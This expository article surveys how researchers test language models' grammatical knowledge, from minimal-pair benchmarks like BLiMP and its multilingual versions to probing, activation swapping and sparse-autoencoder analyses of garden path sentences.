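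A model's score also depends on which words the test uses. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, objected that agreement tests use only a few verbs. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model prefers "are" to "is" but also prefers "exists" to "exist". The model scores 100% on a test with only the first pair and 50% on a test with both.

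Newman and colleagues proposed two measures. One counts how often the model prefers the correct form across a large set of verbs, all weighted equally. The other gives more weight to the verbs that the model is likely to produce:

Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

The sums include all the verbs. On BLiMP's agreement templates, the largest GPT-2 model scored 91% with the original verbs, 75% with equal weighting and 82% with the second measure. Part of GPT-2's drop may come from ambiguous phrases such as "The officer experience", which looks like an agreement error but could continue as "The officer experience is overwhelming". The models usually produced correct forms but were much less reliable with verbs they rarely predicted in that context.

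### What probability can reveal about grammar

Evelina Leivada and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024. People can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. If a model's probabilities reveal what it knows about grammar, they argued, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No fixed threshold works, as Marvin and Linzen had already noted. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, including Levy, replied in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) that we should not expect such a threshold even from a model that has learned the grammar.

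In their theory, a writer starts with a message m and usually expresses it grammatically (g = 1) but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over every message and both values of g. To simplify, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form and that errors are rare. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then close to the probability of its message. An ungrammatical sentence one error away has roughly that probability multiplied by ε, the small chance of an error, and by a factor A that they treat as constant:

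log₂ P(grammatical) ≈ log₂ P(m)

log₂ P(ungrammatical) ≈ log₂ P(m) + log₂ ε + log₂ A

Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the surprisal added by the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error adds 8 bits. A common message might have a surprisal of 30 bits when written correctly and 38 with the error, and a rare message 45 and 53. The grammatical version is more probable within each pair. But the ungrammatical version of the common message, at 38 bits, is more probable than the grammatical version of the rare one, at 45, so any threshold that accepts the grammatical rare message will also accept the ungrammatical common one.

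GPT-2 shows the same pattern. It assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several.

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For the English pairs, they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta.

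1. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because they share a message. They did, in both languages. As predicted, the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning.

2. The gap in log probability within a pair should grow with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both languages. This relationship should also weaken as the sentences become less similar in meaning, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied too little in similarity, or that the model they used to measure similarity was worse in Chinese.

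3. Probability should separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in pairs. The team measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency, compared with about 80% accuracy within pairs.

The third result does little to settle the dispute, because a model that had learned little grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. The second is better evidence for the theory, since it links the model's preferences to human judgments made one sentence at a time. The theory also explains why loosely matched pairs are a problem. A model may give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" only because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". Hu and colleagues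 make a similar criticism of the test by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, which used sentences from linguistics publications. They argue that such a test can underestimate what a model knows if the pairs are not matched closely enough in meaning.

### Benchmarks in other languages

Researchers have since built versions of BLiMP for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish and other languages. The broadest, MultiBLiMP, has 121,305 pairs in 101 languages, generated automatically from annotated texts and lists of word forms. It tests only agreement, which can make models look better at grammar than they are. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tests 50 grammatical phenomena in Romanian, and native speakers chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. The multilingual model EuroLLM-9B scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs but only 82% on BLiMP-RO's handwritten pairs.

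In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on the special form of a name that standard Ukrainian requires when addressing someone. The models gave a higher probability to the correct form in only 15% of pairs, far below chance. This may be because the prescribed form is less common in their training text, since a model's probabilities reflect what people write. Models with extra training on Ukrainian text did much better.

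The Ukrainian study also shows how much the scoring formula matters. Dividing each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens raised the score on forms of address from 15% to 32% and lowered the score on agreement from 95% to 89%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests that includes BLiMP, divides by length this way, but the original BLiMP does not, so published BLiMP scores are not always comparable.

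### Asking the model instead

A researcher can also show a model both sentences and ask which one is grammatical. Chen and Jumelet compared the two methods on MultiBLiMP, using the largest model in each of the six families. Models trained to follow instructions averaged 78% accuracy by probability and 70% when asked. The difference varied widely between models. Llama 3 scored 79% by probability and 57% when asked, while Gemma 4 scored 76% by probability and 82% when asked.

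Gemma 4 scored 86% by probability before its instruction training and 10 points lower afterward. The training may have weakened its grammatical preferences, but the drop may also partly reflect a change in format, because Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain sentences and put the same sentences inside a chat template for instruction-trained models.

Answers can also depend on the order of the options. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the sentences. Ten of their 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, so they almost always picked the same position. One base model with 12 billion parameters had the third-highest accuracy when asked, 85%, but chose consistently in only 19% of pairs. Only four models, all trained to follow instructions, were consistent in more than 60% of pairs. Asking and comparing probabilities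 gave similar accuracy for three of them, and the fourth did slightly better by probability. The choice of method may therefore matter little for models that can follow the question, although none of those four had more than 8 billion parameters.

When a provider withholds token probabilities, researchers cannot calculate surprisal at a target region or for a whole sentence, so they can only ask the model for its judgment. For this reason, Babarytskyi and colleagues could not check whether large closed models make the same mistake with forms of address. Asking about each pair of sentences in both orders takes one extra query and shows whether the model's answer depends on the sentences or just on their positions.

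## Judging what a behavioral result shows about internal representations

The 2019 paper presented psycholinguistic tests as a way to study a network's internal representations, but surprisal is a measure of output. Suppose a network, like GRNN, assigns higher surprisal to an early full stop when the sentence begins with "as". A researcher might make any of three claims about it:

1. The network's output is sensitive to the structure. Its predictions change when a subordinate clause still lacks a main clause.
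2. The network represents the structure abstractly. Some internal state means that a main clause has yet to come, and it is the same state whether the sentence began with "as", "when" or "because".
3. A particular mechanism uses the representation. The network makes the full stop improbable because it is in that state.

The surprisal difference supports the first claim directly and also shows a little about what happens inside the network. The two versions of the sentence are identical apart from "as", so the predictions can differ only if some information about "as" affects the network when it predicts the full stop. This information need not be abstract, because the network could have learned a separate pattern for each conjunction, or just that sentences beginning with "as" tend to be long. It also need not be a running record of the sentence. An LSTM must carry everything forward from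 word to word, but a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, can draw directly on its activations at earlier words.

More behavioral data can narrow the possibilities. In their article on linguistics and language models, Futrell and Mahowald argue that with enough data, researchers can infer an underlying formal structure in a network, just as they can in a person. Linguists already do this when they infer a speaker's grammar from acceptability judgments. Each test with new words or a longer clause rules out another shortcut. However, surprisal still cannot distinguish between networks that assign the same probabilities.

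### Restricting the training text

A network may pass a test because it saw very similar sentences in training. Researchers can rule this out by controlling the training text. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The text had sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Such text perfectly fits two rules, one in which the verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the nearest earlier noun. After "The key to the cabinets", the first rule gives "is" and the second gives "are". The networks preferred "is".

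The networks could not have memorized this pattern, because it never occurred in their training text, so the result is better evidence of an abstract rule than the same preference would be in a network trained on ordinary English. The result does not show which rule the networks learned, since a rule that the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence would also give "is" in this example.

What a network learns also depends on its training task. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentaries on the article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe a 2018 study in which recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. When Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training task, their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

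### What a probing classifier can find

To build a probing classifier for the number of the subject, a researcher records a network's activations for many sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and trains the classifier to predict the labels. A linear probe gives each activation x a score

a · x + b

where a is a direction in the space of possible activations and b is a constant. Training chooses both. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about number.

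Probing can also reveal something about the form of a representation. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2021 study in which Papadimitriou and colleagues found a robust representation of grammatical subjects in Google's language model BERT. The representation was a matter of degree, and the subjects of passive and intransitive verbs were less subject-like than those of active transitive verbs.

But a network may contain information that it never uses. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) points out that a probe can be accurate even if the model does not rely on the same distinction in its later computations. A flexible probe can also learn a task largely by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also training the probe on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorize. If it does well on those too, its accuracy on the original task is weak evidence about the network.

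### Testing use by swapping activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the relevant activations and observing the output. Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to compare methods of doing this, adapting 28 of its 29 tasks from SyntaxGym.

Adapting SyntaxGym into CausalGym required two changes. SyntaxGym compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, but studying how a model gets from subject to verb requires two grammatical sentences. CausalGym therefore pairs "The author near the senators", which should lead to "is", with "The authors near the senators", which should lead to "are". SyntaxGym's suites were also too small for training the methods, so Arora and colleagues turned them into templates and used 400 generated pairs per task for training and 100 for testing.

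In each test, they ran the model on both openings. They then ran it on the first one again, but replaced part of its activation, at one layer and one word, with the matching part from the second. If b is the activation from the first opening, s the activation from the second and a a direction of length 1, the new activation is

b + (s · a − b · a) a

Only the component along a changes. If that component carries the number of the subject, the model should now continue "The author near the senators" with "are". The size of the effect is

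log [ P(is) / P(are) before the swap × P(are) / P(is) after it ]

Suppose the model assigns "is" four times the probability of "are" before the swap, and "are" twice the probability of "is" afterward. The odds have shifted by a factor of 8, so the effect is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. A swap that doesn't change the odds has an effect of 0.

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the direction a in nine open models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. One method uses the direction a linear probe learns when trained as a classifier. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other. Distributed alignment search searches for the direction that best produces the intended change in output. The table gives average scores for the one-billion-parameter model.

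| Method | Effect | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The control is a version of each task with arbitrary answers. For example, one kind of subject has to lead to "dog" and the other to "give". The model has no reason to connect subjects with these words, but distributed alignment search could often make it do so. After the subtraction, the method no longer has any advantage over the probe. (The probe's own score rises because some of its control effects were negative.)

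An earlier study by Wu and colleagues had found large effects with a variant of distributed alignment search even in a randomly initialized network, which had learned nothing. Futrell and Mahowald similarly warn in their reply that a researcher with an overly expressive interpretability tool can find structure that isn't there. The probe directions are more reassuring because their effects were far larger than those of random directions and survived the control. In these tasks, then, the probes had found information that the models use at least in part.

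Arora and colleagues also traced how information moves through the one-billion-parameter model. After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the model should predict "any". If the sentence starts with "The" instead, it should predict "some". Swapping activations had an effect at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later ones. The model therefore passes the negation along in stages. Early in training it sent the information more directly, and the intermediate steps at "has" and "that" appeared later, one after the other. A surprisal test would show the model getting better at predicting "any", but not this change in how the information reaches the prediction.

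They found a similarly complex route for a filler–gap dependency. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) then used causal interventions to test whether different filler–gap constructions share internal structure. Futrell and Mahowald cite the study as an example of how intervening on a particular part of a network can reveal structure that related constructions share. Shared structure is evidence of abstraction, because a representation used for several constructions can't be tied to the wording of one.

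### Inside a garden path effect

To swap activations, a researcher must first decide which distinction to look for. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) instead searched for whatever inside a model affects its predictions in garden path sentences, then tried to interpret what they found.

Hanna and Mueller began with 72 sentence openings, 24 of each of three types, and compared two possible continuations for each. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the politician signed the bill, but if "was" follows, "the bill" is the subject of the main clause. If a full stop follows "The guitarist knew the song", the song is the thing known, but if "was" follows, "the song" is the subject of a new clause. The third type resembled Futrell's "brought" sentences. The main model, Pythia-70m, gave little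 probability to either continuation for this type and mostly predicted "to", so Hanna and Mueller dropped it and kept the other 48 openings.

Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Hanna and Mueller therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation x as a list of features f and then reconstruct it:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + d)

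x̂ = W₂f + c

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors c and d. ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, each feature tends to respond to one recognizable thing.

Hanna and Mueller then looked for the features that affect the model's preference between the two next words. The direct method is to set each feature to zero and measure how much the preference changes, but with 32,768 features in each autoencoder, this would take too many runs. They instead estimated the change by multiplying each feature's value by the average slope of the preference with respect to that feature, taken over several points between zero and the actual value. They kept 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, and labeled them all by hand.

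Most of these features were in the early layers and responded to a single word. One responded only to "the", which favors neither reading, but it still affected the prediction. The later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses, and these affected the prediction in the direction their labels suggest. Others had no clear interpretation. The model therefore used syntactic information alongside cues unrelated to syntax.

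To confirm that the syntactic features mattered, Hanna and Mueller changed them directly. In the "signed" sentences, they turned subject features on and object features off at "bill", and made the subordinate clause appear to end at "signed". This switched the model's preference from the comma to "was". Corresponding changes in the "knew" sentences switched it from "was" to the full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect, and the results held on a larger set of sentences.

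This is much stronger evidence about the model's internals than a garden path effect in surprisal. Hanna and Mueller had labeled the features using ordinary text, where they respond to subjects and objects in all sorts of sentences, so they are not specific to garden paths. The interventions showed that the model uses these features. In ambiguous sentences, more than half the features for each reading were active, so the model seems to represent both readings at once, much as readers do in Hale's account.

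The study comes much less close to explaining the whole prediction. Hanna and Mueller measured this with faithfulness, the average over all sentences of

(preference with only the selected features − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

A score of 1 would mean that the selected features reproduce the model's preference. The "knew" features scored 0.20. The "signed" features overshot the preference with a score of 3.48, probably because the selection missed many features that favor the garden path reading. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, the scores were 0.07 and 0.23, and getting close to 1 took thousands of features.

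Hanna and Mueller also asked yes-or-no questions about the completed sentences. Pythia-70m tended to give the same answer to everything, but Gemma answered 83.3% correctly for the "knew" type and 70.9% for the "signed" type. The features behind Gemma's answers barely overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions (0% for "knew" and 0.2% for "signed"). Many of the features most important to the answers simply promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to phrases like "Of course". Changing the syntactic features made little difference to the accuracy of the answers.

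A correct answer about a sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model has used its syntactic analysis of that sentence. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald raise the related possibility that a model uses an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about grammar than to produce ordinary text. If so, asking a model for a judgment and measuring its surprisal may test different things even when the scores agree.

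### How tidy are the mechanisms?

In their reply to commentaries on their 2026 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald maintain that language models represent hierarchical structure. They cite behavioral tests but call the evidence from probing and causal interventions more important, because it begins to explain why a model gives the output it does. They also accept that models sometimes analyze sentences wrongly and do not always generalize as people do.

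Futrell and Mahowald doubt that anyone will find a clean grammatical algorithm inside a model. They imagine a single neuron that is positive exactly when one word stands in a certain structural relation to another, and say that no experiment would ever give such a clean result. They treat grammatical structure as a "real pattern", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a description that leaves out most of the underlying detail but still predicts well. Beliefs are the standard example. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there may be nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to the belief, but attributing it to them still helps predict what they will say. In the same way, "grammatical subject" could be a real pattern even if it doesn't match any one circuit.

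In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière replies that this sets too low a standard for research on mechanisms. Many statistical regularities would count as real patterns, whereas a linguistic theory traditionally proposes a procedure for building and changing structures. Millière thinks that language models implement specific algorithms that researchers can identify. Researchers would write a proposed algorithm as a set of variables, such as the number of the subject and the form of the verb, and match each variable to part of the network. They would then swap activations between sentences and check whether the output always changes as the algorithm predicts.

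Millière acknowledges that any network could count as implementing any algorithm if the way of matching variables to activations is complicated enough. The remedy is to allow only fairly simple matches and to require correct predictions for new kinds of sentences and interventions. Distributed alignment search's success with "dog" and "give" shows why these restrictions are necessary.

Futrell and Mahowald welcome this research but expect messier answers. They note that brains are also distributed systems and perform many computations only approximately, so requiring an exact circuit would rule out linguistic competence in people too. Hanna and Mueller's results fit this expectation better than they fit Millière's, since reproducing one preference took hundreds of features even in a small model. But that count depends on how the autoencoders divide the activations, and a better method might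 find a simpler organization.

### From networks to people

Even a complete account of how a network works would not show that people use the same mechanism. Two of the commentaries make this point using David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) argues that language models are useful tools but poor models of human language processing at all three of Marr's levels of analysis. Futrell and Mahowald argue that a hard problem has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should resemble each other. Resnik objects that language consists of very distinct subproblems, and that different mechanisms often do the same job. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation, and a computer can calculate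 Fibonacci numbers with a loop or with a procedure that calls itself. Resnik also imagines aliens who become excellent conversationalists by reading nearly everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours.

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, are more sympathetic to using surprisal but compare it to a 1960s theory that linked a sentence's difficulty to the number of grammatical transformations in it. Psycholinguists now mostly treat that theory as a cautionary tale. The effects of predictability come entirely from probabilities in a language model but may have other causes in people. Nair and Phillips think that language models' probabilities can be a useful part of a theory of reading, but that the theory must also describe the mental steps involved.

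Futrell and Mahowald agree that matching behavior does not establish matching mechanisms, and that convergence may not happen even if it is possible in theory. They are more optimistic, partly because they think psycholinguists have exaggerated the division of language into subproblems, and partly because recent work has found parallels between transformers and models of human working memory. They also respond to Resnik's shark analogy, arguing that if dolphin scientists suddenly had sharks whose brains were easy to probe, they would learn a lot about catching prey even if the mechanisms turned out to be different. This is a good reason to study language models as a source of hypotheses about people, but researchers would still have to test those hypotheses on people.
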